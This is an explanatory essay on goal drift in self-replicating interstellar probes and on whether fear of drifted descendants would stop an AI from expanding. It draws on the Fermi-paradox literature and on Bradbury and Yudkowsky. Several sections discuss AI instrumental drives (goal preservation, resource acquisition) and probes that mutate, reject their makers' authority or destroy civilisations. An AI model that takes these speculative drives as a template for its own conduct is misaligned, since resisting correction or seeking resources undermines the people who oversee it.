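# Goal drift in self-replicating probes and whether it deters machine expansion

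## Self-replicating probes and the ways their goals could change

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that would build copies of itself from material it finds at its destination and send them on to other stars. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could reproduce. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a history of the field, Michael Arbib was the first to suggest such probes in the scientific literature, in 1974.

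Each probe's copies make further copies, so a single launch could in principle reach every star in the galaxy. But after many rounds of copying, a probe might pursue something the original builder never wanted, a change called goal drift. If the builder is an AI with goals of its own, goal drift could turn its probes' descendants into its rivals. An AI that foresaw this might limit its expansion, or it might expand anyway and see its probes split into lineages (a lineage is a probe and all its descendants) with different goals.

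### The Fermi paradox

The question grew out of the debate over the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) explains that, under modest assumptions about how well other civilisations can travel, communicate or alter their surroundings, people on Earth should see evidence of them, but they see none. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. In *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, Gray (2016) reviewed the recollections of people at the table and concluded that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. Twenty-five years after that lunch, the astronomer Michael Hart made the argument that now carries Fermi's name.

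Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, considered four explanations for why no beings from space are on Earth now: they cannot make the trip, they choose not to, they have not had time, or they came once and left. Hart rejected all four and concluded that humans are probably the first civilisation in the galaxy. To test whether others have had time, Hart assumed that ships fly at a tenth of the speed of light and that each colony sends out its own expeditions. The frontier would then cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years with no pause between trips, or in roughly twice that if colonists wait at each star for about as long as a voyage takes. If lack of time explained their absence, the first travellers must have set out within the last 2 million years, which Hart thought too great a coincidence in a galaxy some 10 billion years old.

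Hart had colonists in mind and mentioned robots only in passing. The physicist Frank Tipler considered machines instead. In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, he described a probe with human-level intelligence that brakes at a star, mines asteroids and comets, builds copies of itself and its rocket, and launches them toward the nearest stars. The parent stays behind to explore and report home. Tipler assumed that stars are 5 light-years apart, that probes travel at one-twentieth of the speed of light, and that building the copies takes 100 years. Each step would then take 200 years, including the flight, and the probes would spread through the whole galaxy in 4 million years. With the rockets of the day, which reached about 0.0003 of the speed of light, it would take 300 million years.

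Later estimates of the time needed to spread through the galaxy vary widely but remain well below the galaxy's age. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, cite a range of 50 million to one billion years for ships travelling well below the speed of light. In April 2026, Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, reported the astronomer Jason Wright's estimate that probes as slow as the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star within 2 billion years, a fifth of the galaxy's age.

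Probes make the paradox harder to resolve because they avoid most of the obstacles that might stop colonists. Colonists need to survive the voyage and have a society willing to keep paying for ships, while a probe needs rubble and a source of power such as sunlight. Tipler put the cost at about 3 billion dollars for three initial probes, after which the expansion would need no more funding and would continue even if the launching civilisation died. This assumes that people or machines can build such a device. The physicist Jonathan Katz, one of the readers who replied to Tipler in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), thought self-reproducing machines were too poorly understood to rule out that they are impossible.

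Tipler also assumes that his machines would work for hundreds of millions of years and, as Gray remarked, "follow orders without question or deviation or evolution". They would have to do so through many generations, where a generation is one round of copying. A line of probes that crosses 100,000 light-years in steps of 5 light-years passes through about 20,000 generations. Flying faster does not reduce that number, but taking longer steps does. At 50 light-years a step, it falls to 2,000.

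### How a machine can inherit a change

A machine that builds from a blueprint seems unable to build itself. The blueprint would have to contain a picture of the blueprint, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of 1948, gave the way out. It uses three devices and a set of instructions:

- A constructor, A, takes the description of any machine and builds that machine from a stock of parts.
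- A copier, B, duplicates any description given to it.
- A controller, C, has A build the machine in the description, has B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine, and releases it.

When the combination A + B + C is given a description of A + B + C, it builds another A + B + C and supplies it with a copy of the description, so the offspring can repeat the process. This avoids a regress because the machine uses the description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies its symbols without interpreting them.

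This double use also makes inherited change possible. B copies the description, including any mistakes. If one mark in the description changes, the constructor builds a different machine, which carries the altered description and passes it on. Von Neumann expected most alterations to be lethal, since a random change to a constructor or a copier will usually break it. But he also considered a description of A + B + C plus a further device F, which the machine makes in addition to its own offspring. An alteration that turns F into F′ leaves the reproductive parts unchanged, so the mutant copies itself as well as before but makes F′ instead of F.

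For probes this is the troublesome case. A probe's mission, meaning what it surveys, what it leaves alone and when it should stop, could easily sit in the part of the description that copying does not depend on. Damage there would not stop the lineage. It would produce a healthy lineage with a different mission. (Tipler's proposed remedy was to weave the controlling program so tightly into the rest that damage to it would ruin the whole copy.)

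Worn or badly made hardware, such as a blunt drill or an antenna fitted crooked by the parent probe, can make a probe worse at its job, but it does not change the job. If the probe can still reproduce, it builds its offspring from a correct description, so they do not inherit the fault. Von Neumann also dealt with failures of this sort in lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, where he considered how long a machine can keep running. A computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, can go about seven hours between errors only if a tube fails no more than once in 10 trillion switchings. Such failures might end an expansion by disabling probes, but they would not give the survivors new goals. However, a worn copier may write a false description, which later generations would inherit.

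### Three sources of goal drift

**Errors in the copied description.** A copying error is any unintended difference between parent and copy. Hardware errors count, but only errors in the stored description pass reliably to later generations. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, in another letter in Physics Today, argued that self-reproducing machines will mutate as living things do, because no template guarantees a perfect copy and cosmic rays will keep altering the machines in flight. For example, a probe might be instructed to make five copies and then stop. If a stray particle erased the instruction to stop, the probe's descendants would keep copying themselves until they had used up the asteroid belt, even though the rest of their design was unchanged.

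If each copying carries a chance p of a lasting change, the chance that a line of 20,000 generations arrives unaltered is (1 − p)^20,000. For that chance to be at least one half, p must be no more than about 1 in 29,000. How hard this is to achieve depends on error correction, the use of redundant storage and checking to detect and repair changes to information.

Learning and new circumstances can change a probe's goals even if the description it was built from is intact. Suppose a probe is ordered to survey planets and report to its home world. It arrives, reports, and hears nothing for 10,000 years, perhaps because no one at home is left alive. The probe might decide that "home" now means the nearest inhabited colony, or that reporting is pointless and it should spend its effort on building. If it writes that conclusion into its copies, the change becomes hereditary. Comparing the copies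 with their parent would not reveal the change, because they match it.

Tipler's probes seem especially open to changes in their goals, because they have human-level intelligence and Tipler wanted them to accept new designs after launch so that they would never become obsolete. A probe that nobody can update is stuck with any mistakes in its original instructions, but the ability to accept updates also lets it accept a bad one.

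**Selection among variants.** Selection occurs when variants that replicate or survive better than others make up a growing share of the population. It requires inherited differences, which can come from copying errors or learning, and it can make a rare variant common. Suppose that one probe loses the instruction to survey each system before building, and that this shortens its generation from 200 years to 180. After 100,000 years, its line has advanced some 280 light-years further than the others. If probes pass over systems that already have a probe, the faster line settles the stars beyond. This happens without any probe choosing it, and the variant is no more intelligent or aggressive than the others.

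Selection can also favour probes that prey on other probes. Three other correspondents in Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, pointed out that a finished probe is a richer and handier source of parts than raw rock. They argued that the code that lets probes recognise one another as kin would eventually break down in some of them, and that those probes would begin to consume the rest.

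A low rate of copying error does not settle the matter by itself, because the outcome also depends on whether the rare variant copies faster or slower than the original. A builder might find that hard to predict 20,000 generations ahead.

### Why an AI would care about its descendants' goals

An AI that pursues goals has a stake in what its descendants do, unlike a machine that merely follows a program. The standard explanation comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both argued that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, including goal preservation. An agent judges any future by the goals it has now, so it will usually give a low rating to a future in which it, or a successor, has other goals. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves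 books. If someone altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what its present self values, so the present self has good reason to prevent the alteration. The argument requires only that the agent looks ahead, not that it has a survival instinct or any feeling about identity. Bostrom allowed that an agent might still change its goals for some advantage, such as becoming a more trustworthy partner.

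Another shared aim is acquiring resources. Matter and energy help with almost any project, and Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence would probably gather them using von Neumann probes. The two aims conflict if copying is imperfect. An AI trying to maximize something has a reason to send probes to every star, but also a reason not to, because their copies could end up with different goals.

Whether goal drift gives a founder reason not to launch a probe depends on how much harm drifted descendants do. Let q be the chance that a lineage keeps its founder's goals, V the value to the founder of what a faithful lineage achieves, and L the loss that a drifted lineage inflicts. Ignoring launch costs, the founder gains on average from sending the probe if qV is greater than (1 − q)L. If drifted descendants settle a distant star, make things the founder has no interest in, and never come back,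 L is close to zero and even a small chance of success justifies the launch. Drift then lowers the expected value of expansion but gives no reason to stay at home. It gives such a reason only if the descendants take or threaten something the founder would otherwise have kept. Benford's letter describes changed machines that compete for raw materials when the home world tries to expand, and one that returns deranged to destroy the home world's biosphere.

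### Deterrence or fragmentation

Two predictions follow, depending on how an AI weighs these things. Under the deterrence hypothesis, an AI would limit its expansion for fear that its descendants would become rivals. The other prediction is fragmentation, in which expansion continues and the probes split into lineages with different goals. An AI might accept fragmentation in exchange for expansion, fail to foresee it, or wrongly expect to prevent it.

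Fragmentation could be a disaster for the founding civilization, but it changes almost nothing about the Fermi paradox. A galaxy shared among a thousand competing lineages would still be full of machines, and one of them should have reached the Sun. Goal drift would leave the galaxy empty only if the risk of it deterred civilizations from launching probes.

Deterrence would also have to work nearly every time. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, that would do little to explain the silence. The same applies to restraint. If 99 per cent of 10,000 civilisations held back, a hundred would still expand, and by Tipler's reckoning one is enough. Deterrence could fail more often if civilisations were very rare, but then there would be less for it to explain. The paper's main result is that, once the calculation takes proper account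 of scientific uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the galaxy. If they are, an AI might still fear its descendants, but the silence would not be evidence of that fear.

Restraint could also be partial. Benford guessed that a prudent society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home, and that thousands of such territories might exist without much overlap. If each extended 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) from its home, a thousand of them would cover nearly two-fifths of the galactic disc, so it would not be surprising for Earth to lie outside them all. If there were several thousand, Earth's position outside them would start to need an explanation.

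Hart raised a difficulty for any explanation that relies on civilisations choosing not to expand. A civilisation devoted to contemplation might ignore space in 600,000 BC, he wrote, but its descendants a thousand years later could well feel differently, and so could theirs. Goals can therefore drift even in a society that never leaves home. The same problem applies to an AI that stays in one system for fear of drift. It still has to maintain, repair and perhaps replace itself for billions of years, and its decision not to expand could change in that time.

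## Sagan and Newman's case against building self-replicating probes

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author William Newman answered Tipler in a 1983 paper, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". According to Universe Today, they thought Tipler had underestimated how fast his probes would multiply. Machines that keep copying themselves would exceed one per star, and by now they would have consumed most of the mass in the galaxy. Since this has not happened, Sagan and Newman concluded that advanced civilisations do not build such machines.

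Sagan and Newman describe replicators that carry on until they have turned the whole universe into about 10^47 machines, which then presumably eat one another (quoted in Felton 2022, *The Berserker Hypothesis*). The ordinary matter in the observable universe would make roughly that many machines of 1,000 tons, the payload mass Tipler assumed. One machine would reach that number in about 156 doublings, but the real limit is travel time, because the raw material is scattered over light-years. Depending on the speed of its probes, a runaway lineage would need between 4 million and 300 million years to overrun the galaxy, a small part of the galaxy's age.

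The builders would be in danger too. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, restates the worry that a mutation might free a probe from any limit on its reproduction or lead it to wipe out its home world. Sagan and Newman therefore held that a prudent civilisation would act "to prevent the construction of interstellar von Neumann machines" and restrict the use of such machines at home. Felton adds that civilisations would hunt down any replicating probes they came across.

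The intact galaxy suggests that nobody has released a runaway lineage of probes here, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that civilisations choose not to build them. Tipler could explain it equally well by saying that nobody else exists. Concluding that the galaxy contains prudent civilisations requires a separate reason to think that anyone able to build the probes would refuse.

Benford had offered such a reason a year earlier, in a letter to Physics Today. He argued that a probe that reports back after thousands of years appeals only to a society that plans that far ahead, and that such a society would think through what its machines might turn into. It might hold back to protect its own future interests or to save materials that later life would need. This is a good point about research programmes, but someone who launches a probe for prestige or as a monument gets what they want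 at once and does not need a thousand-year plan.

Two other correspondents, Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos, asked how anyone could guarantee that the machines would not turn on their makers. They expected people to travel instead and to fill the galaxy within 100 million years. If they were right, universal distrust of machines would explain the absence of probes here but not the absence of colonists.

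### Making altered copies fail

Tipler had conceded the danger of mutation in the paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking. He argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can design a machine so that any altered copy fails to work. Wiley defended this argument and suggested that a checksum, a short number calculated from a long string of data, might be enough. The parent calculates the checksum for its own description and again for the copy, and scraps the copy if the numbers differ. Wiley pointed to ordinary computer memory, which stores each bit in a leaking capacitor that the computer must keep recharging, yet very rarely has errors that escape both detection and correction. The Nadjs had objected in Physics Today that an infallible machine would need infinite energy. That may be true, but a builder needs only a low enough error rate, which redundant storage can provide with finite energy.

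Von Neumann's design is a poor guide to what is possible for probes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that his machine had to be able to survive some mutations because he wanted to know how machines could grow more complicated over generations. A probe builder can aim for the opposite, a design in which any likely mutation would disable the probe.

A checksum protects only the stored instructions, however. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a lever arm with a defect that does not break it but reappears in every lever arm it helps to make. Offspring usually do not inherit hardware faults, but this one passes from parent to offspring even when the stored instructions are perfect. A damaged checking device could also let through every later error, and a checksum would miss goals that the parent had changed by learning.

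Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To evolve or not to evolve*, proposed more safeguards for self-replicating machines on the Moon, including kill switches and a ban on learning after manufacture. The kill switches work by withholding materials that the machines can get only from a central supply. Nobody could do this to a machine mining an asteroid belt 500 light-years away. Ellery (2022) noted in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that the kill switches would be no use on an interstellar probe, but that error-correcting codes would be useful.

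### Wiley's comparison with cancer

Wiley also argued that filling the galaxy takes only about 100 billion replications, one per star. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignant cancer. Wiley reasoned that if probes were no safer than cells, the chance of a runaway lineage somewhere in the galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's chance of getting cancer, and that deliberate engineering should lower it further.

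If that figure were right, the case for restraint would be very weak. Suppose the chance that a launch ends in disaster is 1 in 100,000. On the earlier test, which compares qV with (1 − q)L, launching is still worthwhile unless the loss is about 100,000 times the gain. A civilisation might put the ratio that high if it stood to gain some survey data and lose its home world, but probably not if it wanted the galaxy's resources.

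But Wiley counts copies only until the galaxy is full, and probes wear out. If each of 100 billion probes built its own replacement every 10,000 years, they would make 10,000 trillion copies in a billion years, which would erase their advantage over the human body.

The length of each line matters as well as the total. Ordinary human cells stop dividing after about 50 rounds (the Hayflick limit), so errors have little time to build up in any one line. A line of probes that crosses the galaxy in steps of 5 light-years goes through 20,000 rounds of copying.

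Cells and probes also fail in different surroundings. When a cell starts to multiply abnormally, the immune system and neighbouring tissue often stop it. A probe alone at a star has no neighbours to stop it, unless its builder sends several to watch one another. A runaway lineage of probes can also move on to the next star, whereas a tumour dies with its host. A person can live to old age with many precancerous cells, but one surviving runaway probe might be enough to ruin the galaxy for everyone else.

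Machines may have one advantage over cells. Ellery describes a theory that every cell multiplies by default because it evolved to, and remarks that this will not be true of a self-replicating machine. A builder could require a signal to proceed before each replication, so that most kinds of damage would leave the machine idle. Still, replication is a large part of a probe's purpose, and in Tipler's scheme nobody is nearby to give the signal.

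Cancer is also a poor analogy for goal drift in general, because it corresponds only to a probe that multiplies without limit. A probe that copies itself at the normal rate but pursues a different mission is more like a working cell with a harmless mutation, which is common in the body. However, a founder that cares what its descendants do might not consider such a probe harmless. Wiley's comparison does show that 100 billion copyings don't by themselves imply a high risk, but the risk per copying depends on the probe's design, and cell biology gives no estimate of that risk.

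### Whether intelligence makes probes safer

Wiley accused Sagan and Newman's side of "biological bias", an often unconscious belief that computers cannot have the mental range of a human being. Wiley thought they were picturing something like a present-day spacecraft that reckless builders had given the power to reproduce. Tipler's side was picturing a mind at least as good as a human one, which could examine its offspring and recognise any that had gone badly wrong. Wiley argued that if the cancer scenario is unimaginable for a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, it should be dismissed for probes as well.

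The test works well enough against mindless runaway replication, since wise people would not accidentally turn a galaxy into copies of themselves, but it gives the opposite result for goal drift. Nobody would expect human explorers, however wise, to want the same things after 20,000 generations or to keep taking instructions from Earth. Having each parent probe inspect its offspring does not solve this. The parent would catch a sudden, severe change, but it would judge a slight one by its own standards, which may already differ a little from those of the probe that built it. An intelligent probe is less likely to replicate uncontrollably and more likely to reject Earth's authority.

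### Deadly probes

Probes might also explain the silence by seeking out and destroying other civilisations, as machines called Berserkers do in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. David Brin, a physicist and novelist, called such machines "deadly probes" in *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), his survey of explanations for the apparent absence of aliens. In a later essay, *Xenology*, he suggested that a civilisation might release them by accident, as with Saberhagen's Berserkers, or that a paranoid species might build them deliberately to home in on any new source of radio signals and bomb it.

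Brin supposed that one species in 100, or 1,000, or 10,000 was xenophobic enough to do this. In a passage that Felton quotes, he wrote that it "need only happen once" for the result to become the lasting condition of the galaxy. This is an advantage over Sagan and Newman's explanation, which fails if there is even one exception among thousands of civilisations.

A lineage of probes that turned planets and stars into machines would also be easy to detect from Earth. Deadly probes would be much harder to detect, because they could wait among the asteroids, one to a system, and consume almost nothing until they received a signal.

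Humanity's survival is some evidence against the existence of deadly probes. People have been broadcasting by radio for about a century. A probe near Jupiter would have picked up the signals within an hour. One stationed at a star 8 light-years away, able to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, would have arrived about 88 years after the first broadcast it could detect. Deadly probes may still exist that are farther away, travel more slowly, or respond only to a stronger signal. But if they had filled the galaxy long ago, one ought to be here already, and it would have had plenty of time to act.

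Deadly probes would also drift, which is a further problem for the accidental version. Bombing radio transmitters uses fuel and does little to help a lineage reproduce, so selection would tend to favour variants that no longer did it. For an accident to keep the galaxy silent for billions of years, a mutation would have to produce the Berserker and no later mutation could undo it. A deliberate builder would at least have tried to fix the goal in place. But anyone who could keep a murderous goal stable for that long could also keep a peaceful one stable, and so would have little reason to fear launching ordinary probes. Mutants that hunted other probes might not eliminate them either because, as Wiley argued, they could not easily catch probes that spread outward as fast as they do.

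### Everyone would have to refrain

Brin's survey assumed that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity, which he called the non-exclusiveness assumption. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) infers from this that alien species will not all make the same choice about launching probes.

An equation of Wiley's can be used to work out how strict the restraint would have to be. Wiley estimated the number of probes that should have reached the solar system as

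N_r = N_s × f_r × n_r × G_r

where N_s is the number of societies that have ever arisen (each colony counts as a society), f_r is the fraction of them that launch probes, n_r is the number of missions each one launches, and G_r is the fraction of the galaxy that each mission reaches. Wiley's lowest values were 100,000 societies, of which a tenth launch one mission each and each mission reaches a hundredth of the galaxy. That gives 100 probes in the solar system. The highest values give 100 billion.

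The expected number falls below one only if f_r is very small. With Wiley's low values for the other terms, no more than one society in 1,000 can launch probes. With the high values (10 billion societies, ten missions each and complete coverage), the limit is one in 100 billion. A rule that 99.9 per cent of societies obey is at least imaginable, but the stricter limit would require something close to a law of nature.

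Colonies make compliance harder because they decide for themselves. Brin observes in *Xenology* that settlers who practise self-restraint cannot impose it on those who travel far away, and that a selfish group is likely to expand faster than a careful one. The home world may also have many factions. Felton mentions suggestions that a dying civilisation might send out probes to preserve a record of itself or to seed life elsewhere. Such a civilisation need not fear the consequences, because it would have little future left to protect.

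Cost might deter factions that prudence did not. Michael Gerver, another of the Physics Today correspondents, noted how hard it is to get humans to spend 30 billion dollars on something that pays off in 10 or 20 years. He thought the chance that a species would spend it on a project with a wait of 10,000 years could easily be less than 1 in 10 billion. A probability that low would satisfy most of Wiley's range. But Tipler replied in the same issue that costs would fall. He estimated that a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cost about 100 trillion dollars at the fuel prices of the day, and 100 billion if raw-material prices followed their historical trend for another 400 years. More groups could then afford a launch, and all of them would have to refrain.

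Defenders of Sagan and Newman can say that these choices are not independent. If the argument for restraint is sound, any civilisation clever enough to build a probe may also be clever enough to find the argument, so thousands could refuse for the same reason. Humans, the only technological species available for study, offer little support for this idea. In his editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, Ellery describes himself as a former "staunch Saganite" who became sceptical about aliens because of the debate with Tipler. He is now developing a self-replicating machine for the Moon, and his group has already 3D-printed electric motors for it. He takes runaway replication seriously and calls for several layers of protection against it, but he thinks the machines are too useful for anyone to give up.

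The other possibility is enforcement, which Sagan and Newman had in mind. A reader commenting at Centauri Dreams imagined a civilisation that regards every replicating probe as a future Berserker and sends out hunters, designed to mutate very slowly, to destroy the probes and whoever made them. Distance makes this difficult. If the nearest hunters are 1,000 light-years away and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, they arrive 11,000 years after the launch. By then, a lineage that covers 5 light-years every 200 years has spread 275 light-years in each direction and reached several hundred thousand stars. To stop it early, the hunters would already have to be stationed all over the galaxy. The easiest way to do that is to let them replicate, which would make them self-replicating probes too, and they should then also be in the solar system.

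### When one AI decides

Some of these difficulties shrink if a single AI controls its whole civilisation. It has no factions to restrain or voters to persuade, and it could enforce Sagan and Newman's ban at home for as long as it kept its own goals. If it never founds colonies, there are no distant societies to decide separately whether to build probes. Wiley multiplied the number of civilisations by at least ten to allow for colonies. Removing that factor relaxes the required restraint from one society in 1,000 to one in 100 at the low end, and from one in 100 billion to one in 10 billion at the high end.

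That helps, but each AI still decides only for itself. Every other AI would have to reach the same decision, though different builders made them and they may want quite different things. Sagan and Newman's civilisation refrains from building probes to protect itself, but an AI might not mind being destroyed by its descendants if they first did enough of what it wanted. More capable AIs could also be less restrained, because an AI that is better at foreseeing goal drift is probably better at preventing it too, and one that trusts its error correction has no reason to refrain.

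An AI would also lose more than a biological species by giving up probes. Sagan and Newman's civilisation can ban the machines and still travel in person, as Jones and Smith expected humans to do. Wiley pointed out that a fully computerised civilisation cannot separate probes from travel in person, since the same ships carry explorers and settlers, and building the next ships amounts to self-replication. An AI that refuses to copy itself or its ships therefore gives up settling other stars altogether, and leaves them to any AI that judged the risk differently.

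## Bradbury and Yudkowsky on whether a superintelligence would avoid founding colonies

An early direct statement of the deterrence hypothesis appeared in November 2001 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, in a discussion that began with the cost of energy for starflight. In *Fermi's Paradox 2*, list member Spudboy100 (2001) had shared an article by the astronomer Seth Shostak, who suggested that aliens stay at home because starflight costs too much. Shostak imagined a ship the size of the Mayflower carrying 102 people to Alpha Centauri in 50 years. The trip would take about 1.5 × 10^20 joules, which would cost 40 billion dollars per passenger at American electricity prices.

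Robert Bradbury, who had proposed the Matrioshka brain, was unimpressed. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes such a brain as a large number of spacecraft that orbit a star and use its light to run one enormous computer. In a message that Hixson quoted and replied to in *Macrolife* (2001), Bradbury wrote that the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second, so a few seconds of sunlight would supply enough energy for the trip. (He had made Shostak's figure a million times too large. With the right figure, less than a millionth of a second is enough.) He thought it far more likely that civilisations frown on colonies because "colonies are likely to be competitors".

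Years earlier, the astronomer Frank Drake (1985) had mentioned a similar idea, that a government might fear attack by colonies beyond its control. He doubted that human history was a guide, however, and preferred to explain the lack of colonization by its cost. Bradbury rejected the cost argument and applied the fear to superintelligences, whose colonies might start out as copies of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied the same day in *Re: correction Fermi 2* (2001). He suspected that Bradbury was projecting the habits of warring human tribes onto other minds. But he wrote that if a long enough time lag did break any mind into hostile parts, every superintelligence would have a strong reason to pack itself into the smallest possible space. He stated the hypothesis formally as the claim that, for all or virtually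 all superintelligences, the known harm of creating a distant mind outweighs the possible benefit of a colony. He then listed six conditions that would support it.

### Matter and energy are not scarce

A superintelligence with limited matter and energy would have reason to seek more at other stars. Yudkowsky therefore began by supposing that matter and energy are not conserved, so a superintelligence would never need to. A "Friendly" one, his term for a benevolent AI, would then travel only to rescue civilisations that had not yet reached their Singularity, the point at which they create superintelligence. An unfriendly one would have no reason to travel.

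Taken literally, this contradicts known physics, because a star's fuel and the material around it both run out. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018) argued that bases in Antarctica or under the sea will be a better investment than space colonies for some time, but that resources in space, and eventually around other stars, become more attractive as a civilisation approaches the limits of its local energy supply.

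Bradbury's better defence was that a mind might have no use for more matter. In a 1999 message, *RE: "Web-mediated SETI"*, he explained that a computer packed too tightly cannot get rid of its heat, while one spread too widely spends its time waiting for signals, so beyond a certain size, extra mass does little for problems that need the whole machine. He compared the rest of the galaxy to the last crumb on a plate. Ćirković and Bradbury (2005), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, likewise expected advanced civilisations to resemble compact city-states that gain nothing from scattering pieces of themselves across the galaxy. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) also appeals to diminishing returns.

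This argument is persuasive for an AI that wants to think a single, very large thought, but it fails for an AI that can pursue its goal in separate pieces. If the goal is to make as many paperclips or run as many happy simulated lives as possible, a second star roughly doubles the output, even if the two sites never exchange a message.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Re: correction Fermi 2*, Bradbury (2001) also conceded that although a lot of material was underused for now, it would eventually become scarce, and he said that superintelligences plan over billions or trillions of years. A planner like that has a reason to secure material early. In *Re: Fermi Paradox in the news*, Bradbury (2000) argued that endless expansion cannot be the best policy because it must eventually stop. That's true, but it is no reason to stop at one star instead of 100 billion.

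### Light-speed limits hold

Yudkowsky's next condition was that a colony cannot stay in instant contact with its parent, for example through a wormhole with one end carried on the colony ship. Known physics supports this condition, and Ćirković and Bradbury also set wormholes aside as speculation.

How much the delay matters depends on how fast the minds think. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* explains that signal delay usually matters relative to local processing time. Keith Henson (2012), another early participant in the Extropians list, calculated in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would wait 20 million subjective years for a reply from a ship 10 light-years away. He concluded that such minds would live in clusters a few hundred metres across.

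That reasoning would also apply inside Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, which would be larger than the solar system. If it were 10 light-hours across, a signal would take about 1,100 subjective years to cross it for minds running at Henson's speed. If delay alone were enough to turn parts of a mind against each other, they would be in conflict before the brain launched anything. Bradbury instead expected minds inside one brain to grow alike because they share so much knowledge. The hypothesis therefore needs a threshold, somewhere between light-hours and light-years, beyond which sharing knowledge no longer keeps minds alike.

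The light-speed limit also makes expansion harder to prevent. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argued that if light speed limits travel, selection may eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier. This is Brin's point about selfish settlers outrunning careful ones, and it would apply to a superintelligence's colonies too. Commenting on Henson's article, Tim Freeman argued that fast minds may be unable to form large communities, but if one community founds several others that are equally inclined to reproduce, they will still fill the universe, as "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

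### A distant child is worse than no child

Most of the hypothesis depends on this condition, which combines two claims. The first is that a child mind will diverge from its parent if they are apart for long enough. Bradbury defended it with a thought experiment in which the Sun passes close to an unused star, and the superintelligence here sends robots across to build a copy of itself. At first the two have the same goals and moral outlook. Then the stars move apart, and each copy keeps producing new data. Sending even a small fraction of it becomes harder and harder, so the copies cannot stay synchronised. They may not meet again for a few billion years, and by then they would probably not recognise each other.

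At a relative speed of 30 kilometres per second, which is ordinary for stars near the Sun, the copies would be about 100 light-years apart after a million years. A question would then take about 200 years to get an answer, and with the same antennas each bit would need about 10,000 times as much energy as at 1 light-year. Bradbury allowed one exception, in which a family of superintelligences could arrange their orbits to travel through the galaxy together.

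He also thought that copying might cause resentment. A superintelligence whose memory was full could move its less valuable memories into the clone, which would start at a disadvantage and might hold a grudge. It could instead divide the memories equally, but would risk creating something more powerful than itself.

For these reasons, the copies would probably come to know different things. Yudkowsky addressed whether they would also want different things in a later argument with Henson. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a paperclip maker can learn whatever it needs without coming into conflict with distant parts of itself, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated".

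Henson replied with an example in which two galaxies are about to collide. An AI in each wants to steer its galaxy clear, but they are several million light-years apart and might steer into each other's path. Yudkowsky proposed that both AIs store an identical, simple "reference mind" and give it only data that the other could also have seen. The two reference minds would then receive the same input and produce the same broad plan, and each AI would use its full local knowledge to carry out its own part. The drawback is that the AIs must ignore some of what they know in order to be predictable.

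This weakens Bradbury's argument about cost. Two copies do not need to exchange everything they learn in order to cooperate, as long as they kept the same goal and the same reference mind from the start. But it does assume that the goal stays put while everything else changes. Yudkowsky recognised that some designs, such as neural networks trained by reinforcement, do not cleanly separate what a system wants from what it believes. Henson's suspicion that a paperclip maker might begin to wonder what paper clips are for, and move on to magnetic media, is much more reasonable for a system of that kind. (The legal scholar Peter Salib has since raised a related worry about AIs and their successors, which does not depend on distance.)

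The second claim, Yudkowsky's condition that the parent would prefer a nonexistent child to a slightly suboptimal one, is stranger. Ordinarily, a colony that achieves 95 per cent of what its founder wanted is better than an empty star. Yudkowsky himself expected that minds which had drifted a little would still regard one another as a net benefit. To explain how a parent could prefer no child, he supposed that the child might demand a share of some resource that is unique in the universe.

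Bradbury recognised only two resources, matter and energy, and thought both were plentiful for the time being. He expected a clone to cooperate from the start and to continue while supplies lasted, because it would benefit from being trustworthy. He therefore gave good reasons to expect separated copies to diverge, but little reason to expect them to become enemies within the next few billion years.

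### Rival civilisations are rare enough to ignore

Colonies could also protect their founder by reaching a young civilisation before it creates a superintelligence that wants a share of the resources. The harm of creating a colony would deter expansion only if such rivals were so rare that the harm outweighed this benefit. Yudkowsky thought this might be true when each star system is considered separately, but perhaps not for the universe as a whole. If 10,000 civilisations arose among 100 billion stars, the chance of finding one at any given star would be 1 in 10 million, but a lineage that visited every star would meet them all.

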